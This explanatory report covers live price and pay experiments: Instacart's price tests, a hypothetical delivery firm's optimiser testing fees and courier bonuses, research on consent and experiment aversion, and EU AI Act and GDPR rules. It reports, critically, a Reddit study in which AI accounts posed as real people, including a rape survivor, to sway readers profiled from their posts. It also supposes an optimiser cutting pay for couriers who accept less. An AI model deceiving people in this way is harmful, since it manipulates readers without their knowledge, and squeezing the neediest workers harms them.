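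Almost three-quarters of the items appeared at more than one price. For those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the widest gap was 23%. Whole baskets varied less, by about 7%, partly because high prices on some items offset low prices on others. For example, one shopper had the cheapest basket in the group but the highest price for peanut butter.

The most disputed figure is the possible cost to a family, about 1,200 dollars a year. That is 7% of 17,424 dollars, which Instacart's own website gave as yearly grocery spending for a household of four. The 7% is roughly the price gap between the cheapest and most expensive baskets, and that gap ranged from about 4.5% to 8.4% across the five shops. A family would lose 1,200 dollars only if it bought all its groceries through Instacart and landed in the most expensive group instead of the cheapest every time for a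 year, which is very unlikely when tests are short and random. At the Target in North Canton, Ohio, nearly 63% of shoppers saw one of the two lowest totals, and the average basket was only about 2% above the cheapest. On the same yearly spending, 2% is about 350 dollars.

Even 350 dollars may be too high, because it compares the average with the cheapest basket. The average should be compared with what shoppers would have paid without a test, which the researchers couldn't observe. Instacart says the tests showed some customers slightly more than the pre-test price and others slightly less, and it told the researchers that most customers saw the standard price. In Seattle, 62% of shoppers saw a box of crackers at 4.89 dollars, the highest of four prices. If that was the standard price, the test lowered the price for everyone else. In North Canton, most shoppers saw the low totals, so the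 test may have raised prices for a minority. Instacart called the 1,200-dollar estimate "statistically indefensible" but gave no alternative figure in its reply.

Instacart also denied that it or its retailers used personal, demographic or behavioural data to set item prices, and said that it assigned customers to groups at random. Consistent with this, the researchers found no meaningful link between the prices people saw and their age, race, gender or income, although 193 shoppers are too few to rule out a small one. Instacart said, however, that brands advertising on its platform may use behavioural data to decide on discounts and promotions.

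This defence addresses the charge that Instacart studied shoppers to find out what each would pay, but not the complaint that two neighbours saw different prices for the same crackers. In a Consumer Reports survey cited in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* (James, 2026), 72% of recent Instacart users did not want the company to charge people different prices for any reason.

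The researchers published their findings on 9 December 2025. Within two weeks, at least 12 members of Congress had written to Instacart or to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*. On 17 December, news broke that the FTC had demanded information about Eversight, and Instacart's shares fell about 10% in after-hours trading, according to The Star's *FTC probes Instacart's AI pricing tool, source says; shares drop* (2025). On 22 December, Instacart ended all item price tests, conceding that the tests had "missed the mark for some customers". Retailers and brands may still test promotions and discounts on Instacart.

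Instacart's $60 million settlement with the FTC, announced on 18 December, resolved allegations that the company had advertised free delivery and then charged for it, and had failed to tell people who took a free trial that a paid subscription would follow. The case was unrelated to the price tests. The refunds go to customers who paid for the subscription without giving informed consent, and don't compensate anyone for the tests.

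The inquiries continued after the tests stopped. New York's attorney general asked Instacart about its pricing in January 2026, and the House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to its chief executive in March. On 28 October, the FTC ordered nine companies, including Instacart, DoorDash, Uber and Walmart, to explain how they set prices and, if they use gig workers, how they set pay. James points out that this is a market study and that the FTC has made no finding against any of them. On 29 October, DoorDash agreed to buy Instacart for around 17 billion dollars, according to ABC News' *DoorDash to acquire Instacart in deal valued around $17B, companies announce* (2026). Groundwork Collaborative's *Statement From Groundwork’s Lindsay Owens on FTC’s Personalized Pricing Inquiry* (2026) still repeats the disputed estimate of 1,200 dollars.

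News of a price test reaches every customer, including those who got a discount and those who were never in the test, whereas a late delivery disappoints only one household. Limiting the test to 5% of orders therefore doesn't limit the loss of trust to 5% of customers. If the meal-delivery firm earns 1 euro an order and news of a fee test drives away 2% of its orders for a year, it loses 292,000 euros, about twenty times what the higher fee brought in during the test. The firm can multiply that loss by its own estimate of the chance of a scandal. Even if the chance is one in ten, the expected loss is 29,200 euros, twice the extra income from the fee.

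### Why a test weighs more on staff

If a 14-day test puts 5% of orders in the treatment group, a customer who orders once a week places two orders and has about a 10% chance that at least one is in that group. A courier who works ten of those days and carries 20 orders a day handles 200 orders, and the chance that none of them is in the treatment group is less than 1 in 25,000. The test therefore includes practically all couriers.

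This also means the firm can't tell whether the new rule makes couriers more tired or reduces their weekly income, because its control group is made up of orders, not couriers. To find out, it would have to assign whole areas or shifts to the new rule and compare them with others under the old rule.

Couriers who dislike a new rule can't leave as easily as customers can switch services, because they have to find other work first and may have rent due. A test that makes workers' hours even slightly more variable also adds to the instability many hourly workers already face. Williams, Lambert and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales*, cite a 2016 survey of US residents in which 80% of hourly workers said their weekly hours varied, by an average of 38% of their usual hours. Forty per cent knew their schedules a week or less ahead, and only 17% chose how many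 hours they worked.

The support team has less at stake, but it has to handle complaints about a decision it didn't make. If a third of the 560 customers with late orders call and each call takes six minutes, the test adds about 19 hours of calls. After a launch, calls would take almost 27 hours every day, more than three people's full-time work. Couriers may also get the blame. A customer whose food comes late is likely to give the courier a poor rating, and if the firm uses ratings to hand out work, the courier will keep getting less of it after the test has ended. The firm can easily avoid this by leaving ratings from tested orders out of couriers' records.

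### Testing what couriers earn

Tests of pay can do more harm than tests of routes because they change income directly. The FTC's October inquiry covers pay as well as prices. *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay* (Smalley, 2026) reports the agency's concern that ride-share and delivery companies may set pay with opaque formulas that use drivers' phone usage and the payments they have accepted. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that people deserve to know whether firms use personal data to work out the lowest pay an individual worker will take.

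An optimiser could find that figure through ordinary live tests. It might offer some couriers 5.50 euros for a trip that normally pays 6, record who accepts, and offer those couriers 5.50 again next time. Each step would lower the cost per order, but the couriers who accept are likely to be those who most need the money, and the optimiser would then pay them less because they had accepted. The FTC's orders only request information, so they don't show that any company does this. A manager who gives an optimiser control of courier pay should still expect it to try this, unless the written limits forbid basing a courier's pay on their past acceptances.

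Even a bonus test that uses no personal data can hurt some couriers badly while average pay stays the same. Suppose the firm now pays a courier 15 euros for completing ten deliveries in an evening, and the optimiser proposes 20 euros for twelve. Eighty per cent of couriers reach ten, and 60% would reach twelve. The average bonus is 12 euros an evening under either rule, but 60% of couriers gain 5 euros, while the 20% who complete ten or eleven lose 15.

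If 100 of the 2,000 couriers are in the treatment group for ten evenings, 20 of them lose 150 euros each, more than a full day's earnings. A customer in the fee test who places two orders loses 1 euro. The 20 couriers may be slower riders, or the dispatch software may give them the long trips. A guardrail on average pay wouldn't detect their loss, so the firm needs one on individual losses, such as the share of couriers whose weekly income falls by more than 5%.

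It could also make up the losses, which would cost 20 × 150, or 3,000 euros. That is a small sum for a firm that spends 240,000 euros a day on couriers. The difficulty is that couriers who know they will still get 15 euros for ten deliveries have less reason to try for twelve, so the promise changes the behaviour that the firm wants to measure. If the firm keeps the promise quiet and pays afterwards, it gets a cleaner result, but some couriers spend two weeks worrying about money. (Whether it may keep quiet is a question about consent.)

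### A trial in which staff gained

Experiments on working conditions can also leave staff better off. The clothing retailer Gap let researchers test steadier schedules in 28 shops around San Francisco and Chicago from November 2015 to August 2016. They randomly assigned 19 shops to the new practices and kept 9 as a control group. Because they assigned whole shops, nobody worked beside a colleague under different rules.

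All 28 shops had already begun publishing schedules two weeks ahead and had stopped using on-call shifts, which managers could cancel at a few hours' notice. In the treatment shops, managers also tried to keep shifts at the same times from week to week and offered a core group of part-timers at least 20 hours a week. Staff could swap shifts through an app without asking a manager. Some shops got extra staff at times when the sales data suggested that more people on the floor would increase sales.

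In *Doing Well by Doing Good*, Kesavan, Lambert and colleagues (2022) found that productivity rose by 5.1%, because sales rose by 3.3% and the shops used 1.8% less labour. The researchers' first report, in 2018, put the rise in median sales at 7%. Staff worked harder and were late less often, according to Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers’ productivity*. The shops introduced the practices together, so the trial can't show which of them caused these gains.

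Staff benefited mostly from being able to plan their lives. Employees were generally enthusiastic, and more of the experienced ones stayed, but overall turnover didn't change. Apart from the core group with guaranteed hours, most people got no extra work. The average employee in a treatment shop worked about 20 minutes a week less than scheduled. Williams and colleagues could report these disappointments because they had collected data on staff as well as sales, by surveying employees, running paid focus groups and interviewing managers every two weeks.

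Their findings also bear on what an optimiser would propose. Changes in the number of shoppers explained only 30% of the variation in weekly payroll hours, though retailers commonly assume that unpredictable customers make unstable hours unavoidable. Managers blamed much of the remaining variation on headquarters, which changed promotions at the last minute and gave them inaccurate information about deliveries. Williams and colleagues argue that scheduling software, much of which descends from methods for scheduling factory machines, leaves out the hidden costs of instability.

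The extra staffing cost Gap about 31,200 dollars, while Williams and colleagues estimated that the whole set of changes added 2.9 million dollars in revenue over 35 weeks. An optimiser built only to cut labour cost per hour of opening would have rejected the extra staff. The delivery firm's optimiser has much the same aim, to cut courier cost per order, so it will tend to overlook a steadier bonus or a guaranteed shift if the benefit is that couriers stay longer and customers order again. For the optimiser to detect these benefits, the firm has to have it measure courier turnover and repeat orders too, and run the test long enough for them to change.

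## Deciding whether customers and staff must be told or asked

If the firm tests two-order trips in the ordinary way, the 560 customers whose dinners arrive late because of the test will never learn about it. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* notes that social media users don't consent to A/B tests and rarely know about them. Whether the firm must tell people or ask them first depends on how the test affects them, so the answer may differ for customers and couriers.

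### The case for not asking

A delivery firm may change its pairing rule without asking anyone. It has probably done so several times, and no customer expected to be consulted. If the firm may give everyone either the old rule or the new one, then customers in both groups of a test get a service it was already entitled to provide. Assigning them at random takes no choice away from them, because they never had a choice of rule. Without a test, the firm will still impose one of the two rules on everyone.

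*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the argument with Pearson Education, which randomly gave students at different schools one of three versions of its teaching software, two with encouraging messages and one without. Critics condemned the test when the press reported it, although nobody seems to have minded the earlier software, which had no messages either. The students who saw no messages attempted more problems. If Pearson had followed its instincts instead of running the test, it might well have given everyone the messages, which was the worse option.

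Meyer (2019), in a talk of the same title, goes further and argues that organisations able to randomise often have an ethical obligation to find out what their policies do. Otherwise, Meyer explains in Nautilus' *Our aversion to A/B testing on humans is dangerous*, they rely on the intuitions of whoever runs the company.

### Where the argument breaks down

The argument relies on the assumption that a mixture of two acceptable versions is also acceptable. This is plausible for pairing, where luck already decides which orders travel alone, but much less plausible for fees. The firm may charge everyone 3.00 euros or everyone 3.50, but charging one neighbour 3.00 and another 3.50 for the same trip is a third policy, which the firm has to defend separately.

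The argument also assumes that the firm would otherwise launch one of the versions. An optimiser can easily propose tests for which this is false. For example, it might charge a few hundred customers a fee of 6 euros, which the firm would never introduce, because extreme fees reveal a lot about how demand responds to price. The firm can't tell those customers that they would have faced the fee anyway. It can block such tests by requiring every version to be one that it would be willing to launch for everyone and explain in public.

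Even under this rule, customers in a secret test lose protections they would have in an open launch. When a firm raises its fee for everyone, newspapers report it, rivals advertise their lower fees, and customers can leave in protest. In a secret test, each customer sees only their own fee and has no reason to compare it with a neighbour's. They can still decline to order, but they can't refuse to take part in an experiment they don't know about.

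An older objection, from Kant's ethics, is that nobody should be treated merely as a means to other people's ends. Every firm uses its customers as a means to profit, but customers know this and agree to it because they want the meal. They haven't agreed to a slower trip so that the firm can learn something. Defenders of testing can answer that customers haven't agreed to a slower trip in an untested launch either. This answer works when the firm is learning how to serve the same customers better, but it is weak when the firm wants to learn something they would rather it didn't know, such as how much more they would pay.

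### Facebook, Reddit and the hospitals

For one week in January 2012, Facebook hid some of the emotional posts in the feeds of 689,003 users. According to *Public attitudes towards social media field experiments* (Straub, Burton and colleagues, 2024), the researchers showed people fewer positive posts, without their knowledge, to see if they would express more sadness. Those who saw fewer positive posts then used roughly one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts. There was an outcry when the study was published in 2014.

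Facebook would have been very unlikely to announce a feed with fewer of your friends' happy posts as a new feature, although it could say that its software already chose which posts people saw, so users had never had a right to an unfiltered feed. The tiny average effect doesn't rule out harm to a few people who were already depressed, and the company had no plan to find them. Straub and colleagues raise a similar worry about a LinkedIn test that varied the contacts its software suggested and may have affected people's job prospects in ways nobody will ever fully know.

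The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit was worse, because no version of it was acceptable. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers used AI to write more than 1,700 comments on Change My View, a forum where members post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The AI accounts posed as people, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. For some replies, software first guessed the reader's age, gender and politics from their past posts. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments, and its members learned of the experiment only after it ended. Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

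The argument for not asking doesn't apply here, because the researchers had no permission to deceive everyone and so couldn't claim permission to deceive some. An optimiser that writes messages to customers could raise the same problem. If it tests a note from a courier who doesn't exist, or an arrival time earlier than its own estimate, general notice won't excuse either deception.

Hospitals offer the best precedent for experimenting on people without asking them. They often treat a trial of something like a safety checklist as quality improvement, which in the US exempts it from the consent rules for research, as Meyer and colleagues note. Kohavi and colleagues add that randomising patients does not necessarily make such a project research. For example, NYU Langone, a New York hospital group, randomly chose which discharged patients got a follow-up call and found that the calls did not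 reduce readmissions.

Requiring consent would often defeat the purpose of such a trial. Vogt, Heck and colleagues explain in *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials* that a hospital wants to know how a policy works on everyone it would apply to, and a trial that includes only volunteers can't show that. The same is true of a rule for pairing orders. But patients and hospitals both want fewer infections, whereas two-order trips save the firm money at the risk of making the customer's dinner late. The hospital precedent is therefore weaker for a change that only cuts costs than for one that might also speed up delivery.

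It is weaker still for staff. In 2014 and 2015, the FIRST trial randomly assigned 117 US surgical training programmes either to keep the usual limits on trainees' shifts or to waive some of them, without asking each trainee. Patients did no worse under the looser limits, but trainees more often reported that work cut into their rest and family life. A trainee who objected would have had to leave the programme. Vogt and colleagues report that doctors, ethicists and regulators criticised the trial. Couriers are in much the same position as the trainees, but staying in the job is less likely to lead to a high salary.

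### Do people object to experiments as such?

Meyer and colleagues suspected that many people dislike experiments, whatever the experiments compare. They asked 413 people online about a hospital director who wants doctors to follow a safety checklist. Each person read about only one decision by the director and rated it from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). Printing the checklist on doctors' badges scored 3.93 on average, and hanging it on posters scored 4.35. Randomly assigning patients to one or the other, to see which worked better, scored 2.74.

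Across 16 studies with 5,873 people, Meyer and colleagues found this pattern in eight of the nine areas they tried, including retirement plans and self-driving cars. Healthcare workers reacted as strongly as the public. In the four experiments where the researchers analysed people's comments, 18% of those who read about a test complained that nobody had asked or told the patients, compared with fewer than 1% of those who read about a plain policy. None of the descriptions mentioned consent.

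Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2020) reached the opposite conclusion in *Critical condition*, based on six studies of companies. In the registered plan for one study, the question was whether it was "okay for Amazon to do this". People who accepted all the policies in an experiment also accepted the experiment, even if it involved deception, unequal outcomes and no consent. When they rejected one of the policies, they rejected the experiment too, but less strongly.

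Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, argue that Meyer and colleagues made the wrong comparison. Suppose a test randomly gives people a dessert with dairy or one with peanuts. If 30% of people can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts, each dessert is unacceptable to 30%, but the test is unacceptable to 60%, even if nobody dislikes experiments. The retirement figures in Meyer and colleagues' study fit this explanation. Of the people who read about each policy, 19.4% objected to it, while 36.8% objected to the experiment. If nobody objected to both policies, nearly 39% would object to one or the other.

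A fair comparison is between each person's rating of the experiment and their rating of the policy they like less. Meyer and colleagues had shown each person only one option, so Dietvorst and colleagues used 99 new participants to estimate how one person's two ratings are related. In the seven scenarios they reanalysed, the experiment then scored 3.48 and the less-liked policy 3.44, so the aversion to experiments disappeared. They didn't reanalyse the hospital scenarios but criticised the descriptions. In these, a director who tests badges against posters seems to be withholding a cheap, life-saving reminder from some patients for no reason, and readers may object to that.

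Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, then had 1,955 people rate both policies and the experiment. In four of the five scenarios, people on average rated the experiment below even the policy they liked less. About 24% objected to the experiment while objecting to neither policy. This is hard to explain without some dislike of experiments, although 37% ranked the experiment best of the three.

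The wording of the question also affects whether people object to experiments. Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb* reports that Mazar, Elbæk and Mitkidis ran seven studies in 2023, with participants from several Western countries, and found aversion only in the one that copied Meyer and colleagues' original exactly. The other six changed details such as the tense and the range of possible answers. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) reply in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* that Mazar and colleagues changed too many things at once for anyone to tell which mattered, and that some of their measures still showed aversion. Vogt and colleagues surveyed 2,149 clinicians and 2,909 members of the public, and found that between 28% and 57%, depending on the scenario, rated a test comparing two policies below both policies. In a related study,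 saying that patients had consented reduced the objections but didn't end them.

Some people do dislike experiments in themselves, but the number depends heavily on how the experiment is described. Researchers still disagree about how much of the dislike is a reaction to what people learn from the description, for instance that an expert is unsure or that somebody will go without.

People's choices about experiments can also differ from their moral judgements of them. Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025), in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, described two ways of encouraging poor households in Germany to replace old refrigerators. When asked which option was morally most appropriate, 39% of people picked an experiment. Another 500 people voted, knowing that the researchers would draw one vote at random and apply it to 200 actual households, and 72% of them chose the experiment. So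 did 67% of a group of 75 officials and welfare workers.

These people were deciding about somebody else's refrigerator, and they could earn money later by predicting the results. The 72% therefore shows that people see the value of evidence, but not that the 200 households would have agreed. Even if most households had agreed, they couldn't have consented for the rest. The delivery firm can best use surveys to predict how customers would react if they found out about an experiment. When Straub and colleagues asked 499 American social media users what mattered in judging academic experiments on these platforms, 38.3% called participants' awareness of the study extremely important, more than for any other factor. Only 11.2% said the same of the length of data collection.

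People's inconsistent attitudes also do not show that consent is unnecessary. Someone who objects to the test but accepts the untested launch can become consistent by accepting both, or by asking for a say in launches too. Meyer and colleagues concede that it is often perfectly reasonable to insist on consent before someone imposes an untested policy.

### Real uncertainty and small risks

Medical ethics offers two conditions that help separate tests that need consent from tests that may not. The first is equipoise, which means real uncertainty about which version is better. Under equipoise, nobody knowingly gives either group the worse version. *Is equipoise a useful concept to justify randomised controlled trials*, a survey of 75 clinicians in Pakistan, uses the term for collective uncertainty, which can exist even when individual clinicians have a preference.

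Minimal risk means that the possible harm is no more likely and no greater than the harms of ordinary life. A test can pose more than minimal risk even when every option it compares is accepted practice. In a US trial of oxygen levels for premature babies, doctors regarded both levels as acceptable care, but more babies died at the lower level. A dinner that arrives ten minutes late is a minimal risk for most customers, but not for a diabetic who has already taken insulin. A courier who could lose 150 euros in two weeks also faces more than minimal risk.

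An optimiser proposes a change because it predicts that the change will win, but that prediction doesn't by itself rule out equipoise. It is closer to one doctor's hunch than to a settled view among experts, and the firm can check how often such predictions have been right. Suppose the optimiser gave each of its last 100 proposals a 90% chance of winning, and only 30 won. The firm then has good reason to be uncertain about the next one, whatever chance the optimiser gives it. If 88 won, the firm can't honestly say that it doesn't know which version is likely to be better.

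In that case, the control group probably gets the worse deal. But it gets the same service as the day before, so the firm could defend a short test on a small sample as an audit of the optimiser. The firm would have much more trouble defending a test that it expects to make the treatment group worse off.

But "winning" means winning on the optimiser's primary metric. The prediction that two-order trips will cut courier costs by 3% doesn't show whether food will arrive later, and the offline estimate of a small rise in late orders is too uncertain to settle the question. So there is equipoise for customers, or close to it. There is less equipoise for couriers, because the saving comes out of their pay. There is none with a higher fee, because the firm knows in advance that every customer who pays 3.50 instead of 3.00 is 50 cents worse off, even though it doesn't know how much money it will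 make.

A firm that relies on equipoise should therefore write down, for each group of people in the test, which version it expects to be better for them and why it is unsure. If it is unsure only about which version is more profitable, it needs another justification, such as consent, compensation or a version that leaves nobody worse off.

### Ways of telling and asking

| Choice | What people get | What it may do to the result |
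|---|---|---|
| No notice | Nothing | No effect |
| General notice | A standing statement that the firm tests certain kinds of change | Very little, as both groups see it |
| Specific notice | A message about this test, before or after it | People may behave differently if they know beforehand |
| Opt-out | A chance to leave | The result covers only those who stay |
| Opt-in | An invitation to join | The result covers only volunteers |
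| Consultation of staff representatives | A say in the design, through a union or elected couriers | Little effect on the data, though the test itself may change |

General notice takes little effort, but a line in the terms of service hardly counts as notice. *Patients’ beliefs regarding informed consent for low-risk pragmatic trials* offers a better model, a hypothetical hospital that uses letters, brochures and posters to tell all its patients that it does research while caring for them. The delivery firm could put a short statement in its app saying that it tries out different ways of routing orders, that software chooses some of these trials, and that it doesn't test fees this way. Because the firm has to write the statement before the optimiser has generated most of its tests, the statement should name the kinds of change that are permitted. If the optimiser is later allowed to test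 other kinds, the firm has to update the statement before those tests begin.

Specific notice can distort a test if only the treatment group receives it. Suppose 4% of customers complain when they get the new pairing rule and a message about the test, and 2% complain when they get the old rule and no message. The rule seems to add two percentage points. But if 3% of a third group complain when they get the old rule and the same message, the rule adds only one point and the message adds the other. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* describes an experiment on US state legislators that used a similar third group. Some legislators got a letter warning them about fact-checkers, some got a neutral letter saying that researchers were studying politicians' accuracy, and some got no letter. Comparing the last two groups shows the effect of knowing they were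 being studied.

Telling people about an experiment may distort the results less than researchers fear. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (2025) reports on 2,254 participants, some of whom learned the hypothesis. This changed their beliefs about the study, but there was no sign that it changed their behaviour. However, they had all signed up for research, unlike a customer waiting for dinner. Where advance notice would spoil a test, the firm can explain it afterwards. Customers then can't avoid the test, but they can still complain, claim a refund or leave.

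The timing of an opt-out matters more than its wording. In the earlier example of uneven harm, lateness rose from 10% to 25% in the outlying districts, which receive a tenth of orders, and the overall rate rose to 12%. Suppose the firm tells the treatment group about the test, and everyone in that group who lives in those districts opts out. The late rate among the remaining customers is 10.6%, below the guardrail of 11%, so the firm launches the new rule even in the districts it harms most. If people can opt out only before they are randomly assigned, the two groups stay comparable, but the result still doesn't apply to the people who left, so the firm should record where they live.

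Individual consent is weak for couriers for a different reason: an invitation sent through the app that assigns their work may feel like an order, and a courier who declines may wonder whether the next good trip will go to somebody else. Courier representatives can object without risking their own trips, provided the firm protects them, and they are more likely than an engineer to know that a certain restaurant never has two orders ready at once. But they can't agree to a serious loss on behalf of an individual courier, so couriers need individual protections as well as consultation.

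### What the firm should do about its three proposals

For two-order trips, general notice to customers is enough, as long as the guardrails hold and the arrival time in the app is honest. A customer who sees before ordering that dinner will take 45 minutes can go elsewhere, which is a more useful choice than a consent form about pairing rules. If the new rule makes the app show longer times, some customers won't order, and the firm has to count these lost orders in the result. The firm should also let anyone who depends on punctual food opt out of paired trips permanently, without explaining a medical condition. Couriers will notice the change within a day or so, so the firm should tell them beforehand, explain how the test affects their pay and ratings, and consult their representatives while it can still alter the design.

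The delivery fee needs more than general notice, because the firm knows beforehand that customers who pay more will be worse off. Telling them in advance would be fair but would change what the test measures. A customer who might accept a fee of 3.50 euros if everybody paid it may refuse on learning that a neighbour pays 3.00. The firm could instead test only reductions from the standard fee, so that nobody pays extra. If it has to test an increase, it should refund the difference automatically afterwards and explain the test to those customers before they learn about it from the press, as Instacart's customers did with its price tests. If the firm isn't willing to give that explanation and pay the refunds, it shouldn't run the test.

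For the courier bonus, the firm should consult representatives and then give every courier specific notice. It has to explain the bonus anyway, because couriers can't respond to a target they don't know about. Letting couriers opt out before the coin toss would lose fewer people than using only volunteers. The keenest volunteers would probably be those who already make twelve deliveries an evening, so the firm would pay them 5 euros more for the same work and learn almost nothing about the couriers who stop at ten.

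If the firm plans to make up couriers' losses, it should promise at the start that nobody will earn less than under the old bonus. The test may then understate how hard couriers would try without that promise, but the firm shouldn't keep the plan secret to get a cleaner estimate.

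## Checking what the law allows

The law may also require some of what the firm owes its couriers in fairness, such as consultation and advance notice. Before running any of the three tests, the firm needs to know whether it needs permission simply because it is running an experiment, and which rules apply to managing workers, using personal data and setting prices. Several of these rules changed in 2026, and some don't apply yet.

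### Whether an experiment needs permission

No general EU, UK or US federal statute appears to require a company to get permission or consent for a routine commercial test merely because it is a test, though a few laws come close.

The best-known rules on experimenting with people are the US federal regulations called the Common Rule, which normally require informed consent and review by an ethics board. They apply to research that a federal agency conducts or funds, and they define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A delivery firm that uses its own money to test its own pairing rule meets neither condition. The rules may not apply even when academics are involved. Cornell University researchers worked on Facebook's experiment with emotional posts, but Cornell decided that its ethics board didn't need to review the study because Facebook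 had run the experiment and held the data.

Maryland law goes further and requires anyone who does research on people to follow the federal rules, whoever pays for it. That would probably cover a firm that ran a test to publish a finding about human behaviour, but not one that only wanted to make its deliveries cheaper.

In 2019, US senators proposed the DETOUR Act, which would have required the largest online platforms to get users' informed consent before including them in behavioural or psychological experiments, and to set up independent boards to review the studies. Congress never passed it.

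The EU has rules for live testing itself, but they cover only AI systems that it classes as high-risk, and only before those systems enter service. The legality of other commercial tests depends mostly on what each version does to people. The firm can usually split orders between two pairing rules if it could lawfully apply either one to every order. A version that would be unlawful for everyone remains unlawful when the firm tests it on only 5% of customers.

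### Whether the optimiser manages workers

A firm in the EU should look first at the AI Act, a 2024 regulation most of whose duties concern high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, several of which concern work: deciding the terms of a working relationship, allocating tasks according to people's behaviour or personal traits, and monitoring or evaluating their performance. These uses are covered even when the workers are self-employed and work through platforms, so classing couriers as contractors doesn't exempt the firm.

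The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) include examples close to meal delivery. A ride-hailing system that sets drivers' pay from demand, ratings and acceptance rates is high-risk, because pay is a term of the work relationship. A system that withholds delivery slots from couriers who often decline work is also high-risk, because it bases that decision on each courier's behaviour. A system that gives work to whoever is nearest generally isn't high-risk, and neither is one that sets customers' prices, as long as the pricing system doesn't also influence working conditions such as pay.

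An optimiser that sets the courier bonus is therefore high-risk, even if the couriers who get the new bonus are chosen at random. An optimiser that sets only the delivery fee is not high-risk unless the firm pays couriers a share of that fee.

Two-order trips are harder to classify. If the optimiser only decides which orders travel together and sends them to the nearest courier, it is probably outside the high-risk class. But the saving comes out of couriers' pay, and the optimiser could be high-risk if it also sets what a courier earns for the second order. The same applies if it learns to give paired trips to the fastest riders, because it is then allocating work by individual behaviour. The firm can reduce this risk by having people fix the pay formula and by keeping couriers' personal records away from the optimiser.

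Having a manager approve each decision doesn't change whether a system is classified as high-risk. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* explains that classification depends on a system's intended purpose, which human involvement can't change. So an optimiser intended to propose bonuses as well as pairing rules is high-risk even in a week when it tests only pairing.

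The firm could build a separate system for pay, but it would have to be separate in practice. According to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*, the same principle applies to AI agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose.

### Which AI Act duties apply now

Most duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. These duties include keeping records, arranging human oversight, and telling workers and their representatives before using such a system at work. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed their starting date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III.

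A high-risk system that a private firm puts into service before the new date is exempt from these duties until its design changes significantly. The amended Act doesn't make clear whether an optimiser that keeps rewriting its own bonus rule changes its design each time, so a firm would be unwise to rely on this exemption.

Other parts of the Act already apply. Since February 2025 it has banned AI that exploits people's age, disability or economic situation to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. An optimiser that identified the couriers most desperate for money and lowered their pay could come close to breaking that ban. The firm must also take steps to develop AI literacy among the staff who run the optimiser, although since July 2026 it hasn't had to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

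### Testing a high-risk system on real people

Article 60 of the AI Act lets a firm try a high-risk system on real people before putting it into service. The conditions, set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*, are much stricter than those for an ordinary A/B test:

1. The firm writes a testing plan that covers aims, methods, places, people and monitoring, and sends it to the national authority. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out silent approval.
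2. It registers the test and appoints qualified people to oversee it.
3. It gets informed consent from those taking part. They can withdraw at any time, without giving a reason or suffering for it, and have their personal data deleted.
4. It makes sure that it can reverse or disregard the system's decisions.
5. It stops after six months at most, or after a year if it has explained to the authority why it needs an extension.

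The firm is liable under ordinary law for any damage the test causes. If a serious incident occurs, the firm must report it and either fix the problem at once or suspend the test.

A bonus test could meet these conditions, but they would affect its design. Springlex's *Article 61* (2024) requires consent before the test, given after a clear explanation of its aims, conditions, expected duration and possible inconvenience. The firm therefore couldn't enrol couriers automatically and let them opt out. It would have to use volunteers, which would make the result less representative. It could repay a lost bonus, but it couldn't undo an accident caused by a courier rushing to make a twelfth delivery.

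Article 60 doesn't cover most live experiments, for three reasons. It covers only high-risk systems, so it doesn't apply to the fee test. It also applies only before a system enters service, so once a bonus optimiser has met the Act's requirements and is in use, the firm can test a new bonus without an Article 60 plan or Article 61 consent. Finally, the Act defines real-world testing as temporary testing meant to gather reliable data and check that the system complies with the Act, whereas the firm mostly wants to know whether a target of twelve deliveries works better than ten.

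Under the definition, a trial counts as testing only if it fulfils all the conditions. Otherwise the firm has put the system into service and, from December 2027, will have to meet the full high-risk requirements from the first day of the trial.

The postponement didn't affect Articles 60 and 61, which have applied since 2 August 2026. For now a firm has little reason to use them, because they let it test a system before meeting requirements that don't apply yet. A firm planning a bonus test could still voluntarily adopt the plan, oversight and means of reversal they require.

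### Personal data

The GDPR, the EU's general data-protection law, has applied since 2018, and the 2026 changes to the AI Act do not alter it. It requires the firm to have a legal ground for using personal data in a test. The firm will usually rely on its legitimate interests, which it must weigh against those of the people whose data it uses, and it must explain this use in its privacy notice.

People can then object on grounds relating to their own situation, and the firm must stop using their data in this way unless it has compelling reasons to continue. A diabetic customer has obvious grounds to object, but the permanent opt-out from paired trips would deal with most such objections in advance.

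Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The firm may make them only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed. If the firm relies on a contract or the person's agreement, it must let the person ask for human intervention and contest the decision. A dinner that arrives ten minutes late or an extra 50 cents on a fee is unlikely to count as a significant effect, but a courier's loss of 150 euros of income in two weeks may well count.

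Random assignment makes only a limited difference here. Software that assigns the courier at random doesn't profile them, because it doesn't use personal data to evaluate or predict anything about them. But Article 22 covers automated decisions with or without profiling, and the courier loses the same amount either way.

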